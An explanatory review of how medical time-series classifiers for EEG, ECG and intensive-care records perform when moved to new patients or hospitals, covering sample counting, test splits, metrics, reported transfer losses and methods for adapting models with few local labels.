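# Transferring medical time-series classifiers to new patients and hospitals: how many labels are needed and where transfer fails

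## Signals, records and the ways a model is moved to new patients

A medical time-series classifier is a program that assigns a sequence of measurements from a patient to a category. It might classify a brain recording as seizure or no seizure, a heart trace as normal or abnormal, or a patient as likely or unlikely to develop kidney failure based on a week of blood tests. It learns from examples already labelled with the correct category. Developers usually train the classifier on one group of patients, the source, and clinicians then want to use it on another, the target. The two groups never match exactly. They can differ in patients, devices, care practice, recording and labelling, and these differences are together called distribution shift.

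A hospital that takes over a model from elsewhere can run it unchanged, adjust it with some labelled cases of its own, or train a new one on local data alone. Which works best depends largely on how many labelled local cases the hospital has. Researchers can measure how many cases make one option better than another for a particular task, but to interpret that number, readers need to know what kind of data was used and what the researchers counted.

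### Three kinds of data

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing seizure detectors, specifies 19 electrodes, each sampled 256 times a second, which produces about 420 million numbers a day. The typical task is seizure detection, in which the model marks where each epileptic seizure starts and stops. A recording may run for days or weeks and contain only minutes of seizure. An expert labels the seizures by reading the trace, but even experts find the start and end of a seizure hard to place because the signal often changes gradually.

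An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. The usual clinical recording is ten seconds long and has twelve leads, which are electrical views of the heart from electrodes on the limbs and chest. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 such recordings from 18,885 patients. A common task on these data is to assign each recording to one or more of five broad groups: normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance, thickened heart muscle, and changes in the part of the trace that records the muscle recovering after a beat.

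Intensive-care units measure patients almost constantly, and their databases hold heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results, drugs and ventilation alongside age and weight. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses nine such databases for a typical task, predicting whether a patient will develop severe acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. A rule derives the label from the later part of the same record, so nobody has to annotate it by hand. The injury has occurred if, for example, creatinine (a waste product in the blood) has tripled, urine output has stopped, or dialysis has begun.

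Outside intensive care, the record is mostly a list of dated codes for diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and test results, which may be an hour or several years apart. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a public benchmark of 41.6 million such events for 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients. A typical task with these records is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

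### A new patient or a new hospital

A seizure detector trained on a hundred patients may be used on another patient in the same ward, with the same amplifier and technicians. The new patient differs in anatomy, medication, the form the seizures take and the exact placement of the electrodes. If the detector moves to a hospital in another country, every patient is new and much else changes too. Londschien and colleagues list the differences they expect between intensive-care units. Hardware and software vary, as do policies such as how readily doctors prescribe a drug or how often they order a blood test. Some databases exclude children or include only patients with a suspected infection, and some barely record a variable that others record every hour.

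When a model is moved to a new patient, the local labels come from that person's own recording, and the model then predicts later stretches from the same person. Dan and colleagues call this a personalised model and require all its training data to come from before the test data, since a bedside detector cannot learn from seizures that have not happened yet. When a model is moved to a new hospital, the labels come from some of the hospital's patients and the model is used on the others. Labelling ten hours from one person may take as much work as labelling one hour from each of ten people, but the first set is better for adapting to that person and the second for adapting to a hospital. For this reason, Li, Denison and Zhu (2024), in *A Survey of Few-Shot Learning for Biomedical Time Series*, separate transfer across sessions of one person, across people and across datasets, and warn against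 comparing methods without regard to which of them a study attempted.

### What counts as a labelled sample

Models rarely take in a long recording whole. Researchers cut it into short windows, and each window either gets its own label (seizure or not) or inherits the label of the whole recording (this patient has Alzheimer's disease). Take one 24-hour EEG, which lasts 86,400 seconds, and suppose that the patient had three seizures of one minute each. The same recording then supports all of these counts:

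| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Labels at one per second | 86,400 |
| 10-second windows, moved forward 2 seconds at a time | 43,196 |
| 10-second windows, end to end | 8,640 |
| End-to-end windows that fall in a seizure | 18 |
| Seizures | 3 |
| Patients | 1 |

Each of these ways of counting is legitimate. *LookAroundNet* (2026), a seizure detector, scans recordings in 2-second steps, and Dan and colleagues recommend scoring detectors both by the second and by the seizure. But from the same data, one paper could report 8,640 training samples and another a single patient.

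The 8,640 windows are not 8,640 separate pieces of evidence. Neighbouring windows share slow drifts, electrode contact and background brain state, as *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) points out, and all of them come from one brain. Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of clustering. If each of P patients contributes m windows, and any two windows from the same patient correlate with strength ρ, then for the purpose of estimating an average the data are worth

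P × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent samples. With 20 patients, 8,640 windows each and a correlation of 0.1, the 172,800 windows are worth about 200. Recording everyone for a second day would leave the figure at about 200, while recording 20 more people would double it. A classifier is not an average, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it gives the right idea of why more windows and more patients are such different things to have.

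The number of samples per patient also varies, even within one task. Londschien and colleagues also predict circulatory failure (low blood pressure together with high lactate in the blood). For that task, eICU, a database of 207 American hospitals, yields about 10 samples per patient, while SICdb, from Salzburg, yields about 57. ECG data have the same problem on a smaller scale. *MedMamba* (2026), a paper on a new classifier, cuts the ten-second recordings of PTB-XL into one-second pieces, giving 191,400 samples from 17,596 patients.

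Few-shot studies, which test models on a handful of labels, count labels per class. A k-shot experiment gives the model k labelled examples of each class, so a 16-shot yes-or-no task uses 32 labels. This count leaves out the other cases that must be checked to find examples of a rare class. In EHRSHOT's training data for new diagnoses of coeliac disease, 62 of 2,623 labels are positive. At that rate, a hospital checking cases at random would have to go through about 680 to find 16 positives.

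A threshold of 500 windows cannot be compared directly with a threshold of 500 patients. Converting one to the other would require the average number of windows per patient, the overlap between windows, the event rate and the correlation within patients. For rare outcomes, the number of events is often the more useful count, because a thousand extra stays without the event may add little information about it.

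### Keeping patients apart in the test

Researchers test a model on data held back from training. If they shuffle all the windows and hold back a random fifth, nearly every patient has windows in both the training and test data. A subject-disjoint split holds back whole patients instead, so no patient appears in both.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four imaginary people to show the danger of having the same person in both the training and test data. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second; two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed hardly separates the groups, and a model tested on a person outside its training data does no better than chance. But if nine of each person's ten measurements are in the training data, the model can classify the tenth by recognising the person,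 since anyone walking at 0.4 metres per second must be the healthy person it has already seen. It scores 100% this way but will still fail on new people. EEG also has strong person-specific patterns, so the risk there is considerable.

Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting training and test data to match the model's intended use. A personalised model should be tested on later data from the same patients, and a model for new hospitals should be tested on hospitals left out of training. When a study adapts a model with local labels, the patients who supply those labels must stay out of the local test set.

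### Four measures of performance

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random case with the event above a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change it, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

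AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of the model's alarms are correct (precision) as it catches a growing share of the events (recall). Random guessing scores roughly the event rate, which for kidney injury is 10.2% in eICU and 3.6% in a database from Zigong in China, so AUPRC values from hospitals with different event rates are not directly comparable. Many papers prefer AUPRC when events are rare, because it reflects false alarms that can barely affect AUROC. However, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not generally superior in such cases. It gives more weight to corrections among the highest-scored patients than to corrections further down, which suits only some uses. Van Calster and colleagues also object that it ignores patients whom the model correctly does not flag.

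Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A model that labeled every window of the hypothetical EEG seizure-free would be 99.8% accurate but have a kappa of 0.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed event rates. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed event rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A model can keep the same AUROC at a new hospital but have a much worse ECE because the event is rarer there. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to local outcome rates, addresses this problem but does little or nothing to improve ranking.

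### Three curves and three numbers

Once the unit, the split and the measure are fixed, one plot can show the hospital's three options. The horizontal axis is the number of labelled local patients, usually on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis is performance on other local patients.

Unadapted use, also called zero-shot, applies the source model unchanged. It uses no local labels, so its performance stays the same however many are available. Adaptation updates some or all of the source model using the local labels. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only local data, so the result is also called a local-only model. Developers pre-train the source model either on labelled cases or by having it predict hidden or future parts of unlabelled data (self-supervised training). A foundation model is a large source model pre-trained on broad data and intended for many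 tasks.

Here is an imagined plot in figures, with AUROC as the measure:

| Local labelled patients | Source model unchanged | Adapted model | Local-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 30,000 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Londschien and colleagues, who set out this scheme for intensive care, take a patient count from each of the three crossings. The adapted model matches the unchanged source model at 100 patients, the adaptation threshold. Below it, adapting does harm, because an update on only 25 patients fits the peculiarities of a small, unrepresentative sample. The local-only model matches the unchanged source model at 1,000 patients, the local equivalent, so the source data are as useful to this hospital as 1,000 labelled patients of its own. A small local equivalent means that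 the target is very unlike the source. The local-only model catches up with the adapted one at 10,000 patients, the crossover point, beyond which the source model adds nothing. By 30,000 patients, the source model is a slight handicap because the adapted model still carries structure from elsewhere, an effect called negative transfer.

The local-only model may overtake the unadapted model with fewer labels than the adapted model needs to do so. In that case, adapting may not be the best of the three options at any number of labels.

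All three numbers are less certain than they look. With few patients, the result depends on which ones supply the labels, so Londschien and colleagues draw 20 random subsets of each size and take the median. The two curves tend to be almost parallel near the crossover point, so a small change in either can move it by thousands of patients. Sometimes the crossover point is an extrapolation because it lies beyond the number of patients in the database. A badly tuned local-only model also needs more patients to catch up, which makes the source look more useful than it is.

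## How models perform at a new hospital or on a new patient without adaptation

How well a source model performs without adaptation depends on the target. The measured loss from transfer can also depend on whether the model is compared with its own score on the source data or with a model trained at the target. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained a model on eICU to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC rose from 0.749 in eICU to 0.769 in MIMIC-IV, the records of a Boston hospital, because sepsis was easier to predict there. A model trained on the Boston data scored 0.824 on the same patients, about 0.055 higher than the transferred model.

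### What differs at the target

Patient mix is the most obvious difference. In the databases that Rockenschaub and colleagues used, 72% of Amsterdam admissions were surgical, while 79% of eICU admissions were medical. Among the stays they included for predicting death, 15.8% ended in death in Amsterdam and 5.5% in eICU. A model that predicts accurate probabilities of death for eICU's American patients will probably underestimate the risk in Amsterdam, even if it ranks the patients well.

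Differences in devices and electrode layouts can stop a model from running at all. An EEG voltage is a difference between two points, and hospitals choose different points. Some store the voltage at each of 19 electrodes relative to a common reference (a unipolar layout), while others store 18 differences between neighbouring electrodes (a bipolar layout). Subtraction converts unipolar recordings to bipolar, but Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) prove in *RobustSeiz* that the reverse conversion is impossible. The 18 pairs link the electrodes into three separate groups, on the left, right and middle of the head. Adding 10 microvolts to every electrode in one group changes none of the 18 differences, so the differences cannot determine the original voltages. Detectors that need unipolar input therefore cannot use CHB-MIT, a popular public set of bipolar recordings from children.

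Sampling rates differ too. Most recordings in the Temple University Hospital collection in Philadelphia have 250 samples a second, but some have 256, 400 or 512. Software can convert a recording to another rate, but it cannot restore frequencies above half the original sampling rate, which the recording does not capture. Sampling rates vary far more in intensive care, where some monitors store a value every 15 seconds, while in other hospitals a nurse writes one down at intervals.

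Treatment policy changes what a measurement means. Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, appear in 43% of intensive-care stays at Charité, the Berlin university hospital, and in 13% of those in MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset, according to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026). A normal blood pressure may mean that the circulation is healthy or that the drug is working. The second explanation is much more common in Berlin, so a model trained on the Boston data has had fewer examples of it to learn from.

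Which tests doctors order also matters, because they order tests when they suspect something. The Charité researchers' sepsis models take 48 changing measurements as input, each with a flag for whether it is missing. If one hospital measures lactate only when a doctor suspects sepsis, the flag is a good predictor there but useless at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone. Rockenschaub and colleagues likewise warn that models can detect a hospital's sepsis routine instead of the disease. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026) note in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* that ECG models can learn similar shortcuts from the recording device, its filters or institutional habits.

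Finally, the definition of the label may differ between hospitals. The current definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score. The usual evidence of a suspected infection is antibiotics plus a laboratory culture. The Berlin data contained no cultures, so the researchers required at least three days of antibiotics instead. As a result, every sepsis patient in Berlin had at least three days of antibiotics, compared with 74% in MIMIC-IV.

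Rules about who is included in a study can have a larger effect. Rockenschaub and colleagues found acute kidney injury in 41.7% of eligible MIMIC-IV stays. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, found it in 4.9% of the stays they selected from the same database. They attribute their low figure to requiring 72 hours of data before the injury, which excludes many patients who develop it soon after admission.

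### Intensive care

Few studies have tested as many models in as many directions of transfer as Rockenschaub and colleagues did in 2023, though their models are no longer the newest. They harmonised 334,812 intensive care stays from databases in Amsterdam and Switzerland (HiRID), MIMIC-IV and eICU, and analysed 311,400 of them. They trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours, and to predict every hour whether kidney injury or sepsis would begin within the next six hours. Then they ran each network unchanged on the other databases. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.21, when they ran the Amsterdam kidney-injury model on eICU. Models trained on MIMIC-IV and eICU generally lost less, especially when tested on each other's data.

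The researchers also trained on three databases together and tested on the fourth. For each outcome, the table shows the two databases with the lowest and highest home scores.

| Outcome | Tested on | AUROC, trained on the same database | AUROC, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 |
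| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 |

Five of the six losses are about 0.05 or less, and the sixth, for kidney injury in Switzerland, is 0.14. Pooling did roughly as well as the best single source, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a hospital without labels cannot tell which single source would suit it best.

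Five training methods designed to make models more portable helped little. One raised the Swiss kidney-injury score from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered the eICU score from 0.804 to 0.656. Pooled models also often overestimated risk, which AUROC does not measure. The nine-database study by Londschien and colleagues, covered later, expresses losses in performance as numbers of local patients.

The Berlin study found a larger fall in AUROC, from 0.84 in Boston to 0.67 in Berlin. The Charité researchers trained networks on MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis within six hours and ran them unchanged on 40,132 stays from eight of their own units. Some of the gap comes from which hours are counted. Patients without sepsis have no onset, and counting all their hours up to discharge includes many from recovery, which are easy to classify. When the researchers cut these stays off at a time taken from a sepsis patient,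 the Boston score dropped by 0.06 and the Berlin score hardly moved, leaving a gap of 0.11. The change of label probably accounts for some of the rest.

The drop in performance still matters in practice. With the alarm set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, patients without sepsis set off 0.25 alarms an hour in Boston and 0.55 in Berlin.

Lee and colleagues show how much the forecast horizon matters. They trained five kinds of model on 83,085 admissions to Ilsan Hospital in South Korea and tested them on 68,615 admissions to a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and 5,623 stays from MIMIC-IV. Each model predicted kidney injury at the moment of onset (0 hours), 48 hours ahead or 72 hours ahead. These are the AUROCs for a transformer, an LSTM (an older type of neural network for sequences) and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees:

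| Model | Hours ahead | Ilsan (home) | Chuncheon | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| Transformer | 48 | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Transformer | 72 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| LSTM | 0 | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 |
| LSTM | 48 | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.851 |
| LSTM | 72 | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 |
| XGBoost | 48 | 0.885 | 0.806 | 0.668 |
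| XGBoost | 72 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |

The prediction horizon barely affected scores at Ilsan, so those scores did not indicate how well the models would perform at other hospitals. At a horizon of 0 hours, the neural networks still performed well in MIMIC-IV, but this is closer to detection than to forecasting because the data run right up to the injury. At 72 hours, the LSTM's score fell by about 0.3 at both outside hospitals.

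Lee and colleagues conclude that deep learning far outperformed the simpler models on external data, but the figures they cite are from MIMIC-IV at 0 hours. In Chuncheon at 72 hours, XGBoost (0.799) and logistic regression (0.779) beat all three neural networks. XGBoost lost about 0.2 at every horizon in MIMIC-IV, though, so simpler models are not reliably safer either. The MIMIC-IV estimates are based on only 273 patients with kidney injury.

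The alarm cut-offs transferred worse than the rankings. With the cut-off chosen at Ilsan, the 72-hour transformer flagged 93% of the MIMIC-IV patients who did not develop kidney injury.

Moving a model to a new hospital changes many things at once, but Devadiga, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested sampling rate alone in *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*. The researchers used heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure from 984 stays in SafeICU, a database from an eight-bed children's unit in New Delhi whose monitors store vital signs every 15 seconds. They reduced the data to five-minute medians and pre-trained networks to fill in hidden values. They then gave the same networks medians over 10 to 60 minutes, without retraining.

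Networks trained on five-minute data performed fairly well on data recorded less often. On hourly heart-rate data, one such network filled in 58% of the hidden values correctly, against 53% for a network trained on hourly data. A classifier built on the five-minute networks predicted shock (dangerously poor circulation) eight hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.87 in cross-validation, and between 0.78 and 0.88 on the less frequent data. In adult databases, with networks trained on adults, the AUROC declined steadily from 0.89 on five-minute data to 0.78 on hourly data.

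The test is easier than a real move to a hospital with less frequent monitoring, because a median over an hour of 15-second data summarises 240 readings, while a nurse's hourly note is a single reading that may be a brief artefact. The researchers also defined shock by the ratio of heart rate to systolic blood pressure, so the label depends on two of the model's inputs.

### Brain recordings

In *The NMT Scalp EEG Dataset* (2022), Khan, Ul Ain and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on the Temple collection to separate normal from abnormal EEGs. The networks' AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.92 on Temple's test recordings, but 0.48 and 0.46, no better than guessing, on recordings from a military hospital in Rawalpindi, Pakistan. Networks trained on the Pakistani recordings and tested on Temple's failed similarly.

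The NMT dataset has 2,417 recordings, 17% of them abnormal, from people aged 25 on average. About half of the Temple recordings are abnormal, and the people recorded were 49 on average. The hospitals also used different machines, reference points and sampling rates. Khan and colleagues converted both datasets to an average reference and 100 samples a second, so the differences in reference point and sampling rate are unlikely to explain much of the failure. The difference in the share of abnormal recordings cannot explain it either, because AUROC does not depend on that share and the test set was nearly balanced.

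Khan and colleagues do not determine why performance fell to chance. The drop is larger than one would expect from age alone, and an undetected mismatch in scaling or channel order could also have caused it. Training on the Temple recordings first was still useful, because after further training on the Pakistani recordings, the larger network reached 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the same network trained only on the Pakistani recordings.

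*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) reports a challenge in which teams submitted finished detectors. The organisers ran 28 of them on 4,360 hours of recordings that no team had seen, which came from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre and contained 398 seizures. A detection counted if it overlapped a seizure, with some tolerance at either end. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity (recall). The winner, a transformer trained on public data from Temple and from Siena in Italy, had an F1 of 32%, detecting 37% of seizures with 1.3 false alarms a day.

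Most developers had reported much better results on data they chose themselves. One random forest fell from 80% to 5%, and the third-placed detector fell from 68% to 30%.

Only part of that gap is a loss of skill, because F1 also depends heavily on how often seizures occur. Mohammadi and Zarei count 469 seizures in 128 hours of Temple test recordings, about 40 times the Danish rate. EventNet, one of the detectors in the challenge, had an F1 of 0.71 on the Temple recordings with 11 false alarms a day, and 0.14 on the Danish data with 20 false alarms a day. The Danish patients had about two seizures a day, and EventNet caught 60% of them. Even with 11 false alarms a day, only about one in ten of its alarms on the Danish data would have been correct.

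Results were more consistent between two similar settings. On recordings from long-term monitoring in Leuven, Belgium, the winning detector scored 36%, and the detectors ranked in a similar order to that on the Danish data (rank correlation 0.82).

Results varied widely between patients at the Danish hospital. For 15 of the 65 patients, each of the five best detectors scored zero. Only one seizure was missed by all 28 detectors, but a hospital that installs a single detector cannot count on that coverage. Short seizures were harder to detect, with a median duration of 48 seconds for those that few detectors caught and 118 seconds for those that most caught.

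Mohammadi and Zarei isolated the effect of recording conditions by altering the recordings. They ran four fixed seizure detectors on public datasets not used to train them, first as recorded and then with 36 simulated changes, such as lost electrodes, other filter settings, lower sampling rates and noise. Patients and labels stayed the same, so any drop in performance came from the changes to the signal. In one case, noise imitating a poor electrode contact cut sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.06. A detector that fails this way misses seizures without raising an alarm, so its output looks the same as it would for a patient without seizures.

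The detectors' own uncertainty was little help in spotting their failures. Mohammadi and Zarei ran two of the detectors repeatedly, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how well the runs agreed. Agreement weakened in only a quarter of the failures.

Even on unaltered recordings, a model can keep its sensitivity but raise too many false alarms to be usable. EEGWaveNet, trained on the American children's recordings in CHB-MIT, detected 77% of seizures in the Siena data but raised 140 false alarms a day.

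### Heart traces

ECG algorithms that detect weak heart pumping have held up best. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested software that grew out of work at the Mayo Clinic. The software uses a standard clinical ECG to estimate whether the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, is 40% or less. The researchers froze the software before the test and ran it on patients from health systems in Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah, each of whom had a heart ultrasound within 30 days.

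The AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the original Mayo algorithm, which used a limit of 35%. Sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity, the share of unaffected patients correctly classified as unaffected, was 83.6%. Both were above 80% at every site. The company that markets the software paid for the study, and Mayo, which ran the analysis, may profit from sales.

This transfer was easier than the others because clinical ECGs are standardised, all four sites measured the label by ultrasound using the same method, and the condition was about as common as in Mayo's original data (7.9% against 7.8%). The model performed worse on patients under 40 or over 80 and on those with known heart failure or a past heart attack.

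The software also rejected 2,040 of the 16,000 records for not meeting its specifications, 1,719 of them because of the low-pass filter setting on the ECG machine. If each rejection counts as a wrong answer, sensitivity falls to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. A hospital whose machines all use the wrong setting might get almost no results. Other ECG models lack this safeguard, and Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) warn in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* of "catastrophic performance drops" at sites with different machines unless developers standardise the signal first.

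Other validations are consistent with the main result. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (2026) pools five validations, including this one, with 101,875 patients, and reports a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.79. An earlier test in Leipzig, *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, found an AUROC of 0.88 in 42,291 pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds, with lower scores in patients with a fast heartbeat, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or slow electrical conduction.

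The cut-off is again the weak point. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) tested the original Mayo algorithm on 4,277 adults from the general population of two Russian cities, of whom only 0.6% had the condition. The AUROC fell moderately, to 0.82. With Mayo's cut-off, however, the algorithm caught only 26.9% of cases, or about 7 of 26, even though it was 97% accurate. A lower cut-off would have caught more, but choosing one requires local cases, and the researchers had to examine about 165 people to find each one.

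## How a pre-trained model is adapted with a few local labels

The Mayo algorithm ranked the Russian adults fairly well, but its cut-off missed about three-quarters of the cases. Fixing that takes only a small change, but a model that ranks local patients badly needs a larger one. Adaptation methods range from changing a single number to changing every weight in a network, and methods that change more tend to need more local data.

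### Recalibration

Recalibration fits a correction to the source model's predicted probabilities. It needs one prediction and one known outcome for each labelled local patient. The usual correction, given in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, is a straight line on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)):

new log-odds = a + c × old log-odds

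Recalibration changes only the intercept a and the slope c. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and c = 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and the correction pulls them towards the middle. With a = 0 and c = 0.5, for example, predictions of 10% and 90% become 25% and 75%. The patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so AUROC does not change.

Sometimes adjusting only the model's intercept is enough. *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model* describes how Japanese researchers started with this adjustment when they updated APACHE III-j, a score that predicts death among adults in intensive care. The score ranked Japanese patients very well by risk but predicted too many deaths. Lowering the intercept enough to halve the odds would turn a predicted risk of 20% into 11%, and 2% into 1%.

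Estimating one or two numbers takes few labels, but the labels have to include events. A count of events has a margin of error of about twice its square root. An event rate based on 100 events is therefore uncertain by about 20% either way, one based on the 26 Russian cases by about 40%, and one based on 10 events by about 60%. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without for checking a model's calibration. At an event rate of 2%, about 5,000 patients are needed to find 100 with the event.

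Recalibration fails when an input has a different meaning at the target hospital. A model trained in Boston, where vasopressors are fairly rare, might overestimate the risk for Berlin patients who receive them and underestimate it for those who do not. Shifting all predictions by the same amount cannot correct both errors. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises that researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of individual inputs, which statisticians call revision. Updating only the intercept is also usually not enough when the source model was trained on a small sample, according to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, because such a model is probably overfitted.

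Revision needs more patients than recalibration because it estimates more parameters. Statisticians can choose between them with a closed testing procedure, which compares updates of increasing size and selects the smallest one that fits the local data significantly better. Binuya and colleagues found 70 papers, published up to January 2022, with guidance on evaluating and updating models, but none gave updating methods for deep neural networks. Those methods come from machine learning.

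### Head-only fine-tuning

Head-only fine-tuning first runs each labelled patient's record through the fixed network, which turns it into a list of numbers called a representation. A small classifier, the head, then learns to predict the label from those numbers.

In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) adapted a public foundation model for coded health records to data from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to MIMIC-IV. The model's developers had pre-trained its 141 million weights on 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code in a patient's record. Guo and colleagues kept those weights fixed and trained only a logistic regression head, which has one weight for each number in the model's representation, plus an intercept. A penalty kept the head's weights small.

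Guo and colleagues trained heads on 2 to 1,024 labelled patients, and a later section gives the results. These counts exclude the full-sized validation sets they used to choose the strength of the penalty. They assumed that a hospital will have more labelled cases for evaluating a model than for training it, but a hospital with 50 labels in total would have to use some of them to choose the penalty.

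Few-label training often uses equal numbers of patients with and without the event, since a random sample of 32 patients might contain no events at all. But balancing the sample distorts the probabilities. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have the event. A balanced sample keeps all 20 and only 20 of the other 980, one in 49, so the odds of the event are 49 times too high. Guo and colleagues undo this with a formula in which p is the model's prediction and b is the true outcome rate:

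p' = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − b) / b)

At b = 2%, a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.02 and a prediction of 0.8 becomes about 0.075. This is the same as changing the intercept, except that b sets the size of the shift, so nothing needs fitting. If b is inaccurate, the corrected predictions will be too, and a rate borrowed from another hospital can be badly wrong. Six of the eight outcomes that Guo and colleagues studied were between 1.3 and 6 times as common in MIMIC-IV as at SickKids. The formula also assumes that exactly half the training cases had the event. If a hospital finds only 8 events for a set of 64, it has to correct for a share of one in eight instead.

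A head cannot recover information that the fixed network has discarded. The Stanford model's vocabulary holds only 65,536 codes, so no head can use a local code outside it. The loss is larger in EEG. In *EEG-FM-Bench*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven pre-trained EEG models and two general time-series models on 14 datasets, and found that performance dropped substantially when they trained only the head. They conclude that current EEG representations are not yet ready for direct use in new tasks.

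### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows only restricted changes inside the network. It keeps a layer's original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W. If W has 200 rows and 800 columns, it holds 160,000 weights. A rank-8 update multiplies a 200 × 8 matrix by an 8 × 800 matrix, which together hold 8,000 weights. Because the update has rank 8, it can shift the layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

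*Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes adapting CBraMod, an EEG foundation model, using data from 40 people. The researchers added rank-8 updates to the attention and feedforward matrices in all twelve blocks, which gave 307,200 trainable weights besides the head. Even a small update overfits if trained for too long, so they chose the number of training passes by testing on people whose data was not used to train the updates. Those people's labels are used to choose a setting rather than to train, as with the penalty in head-only tuning.

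Studies disagree on how much performance drops when LoRA restricts fine-tuning to a small low-rank change. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) found that LoRA could greatly reduce the number of trainable weights without reducing performance, and that updating two or three types of layer usually worked better than updating one. In *NeuroTTT* (2025), LoRA did worst of all the methods compared. The paper's explanation is that the target tasks differed a lot from the pre-training data, and a low-rank change could not reorganise the network's features enough. Both findings could hold if LoRA works well only when the pre-trained features already nearly fit the task.

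Which layers stay frozen may matter as much as the rank. When Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained EEG models, much of the change occurred in the input embedding, which converts the raw signal into the network's internal format, and in the normalisation layers, which rescale values between steps. The CBraMod set-up above froze both, so it may have kept some of the parts that most needed to change from doing so.

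*Beyond Modeling Order* (2026) tested adaptation on recognising emotions from the EEGs of new people, with 3, 5 or 10 labelled examples per class. Updating the whole network worked best. LoRA, applied only to the classifier, came close with far fewer trainable weights and beat ordinary head-only tuning. Updating the whole network can therefore work well even with so few labels, at least when it was pre-trained on the same task. This may not hold for hospital recordings, which are less uniform than emotion experiments.

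### Full fine-tuning and shrinkage

Full fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights and updates all of them on the target labels. It is the most flexible way to use those labels, so it overfits most easily. Results also vary greatly between people. In *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), the fully fine-tuned EEG model Neuro-GPT had a balanced accuracy (the share correct in each class, averaged across classes) of 66% on one person and 32% on another in the same nine-person dataset.

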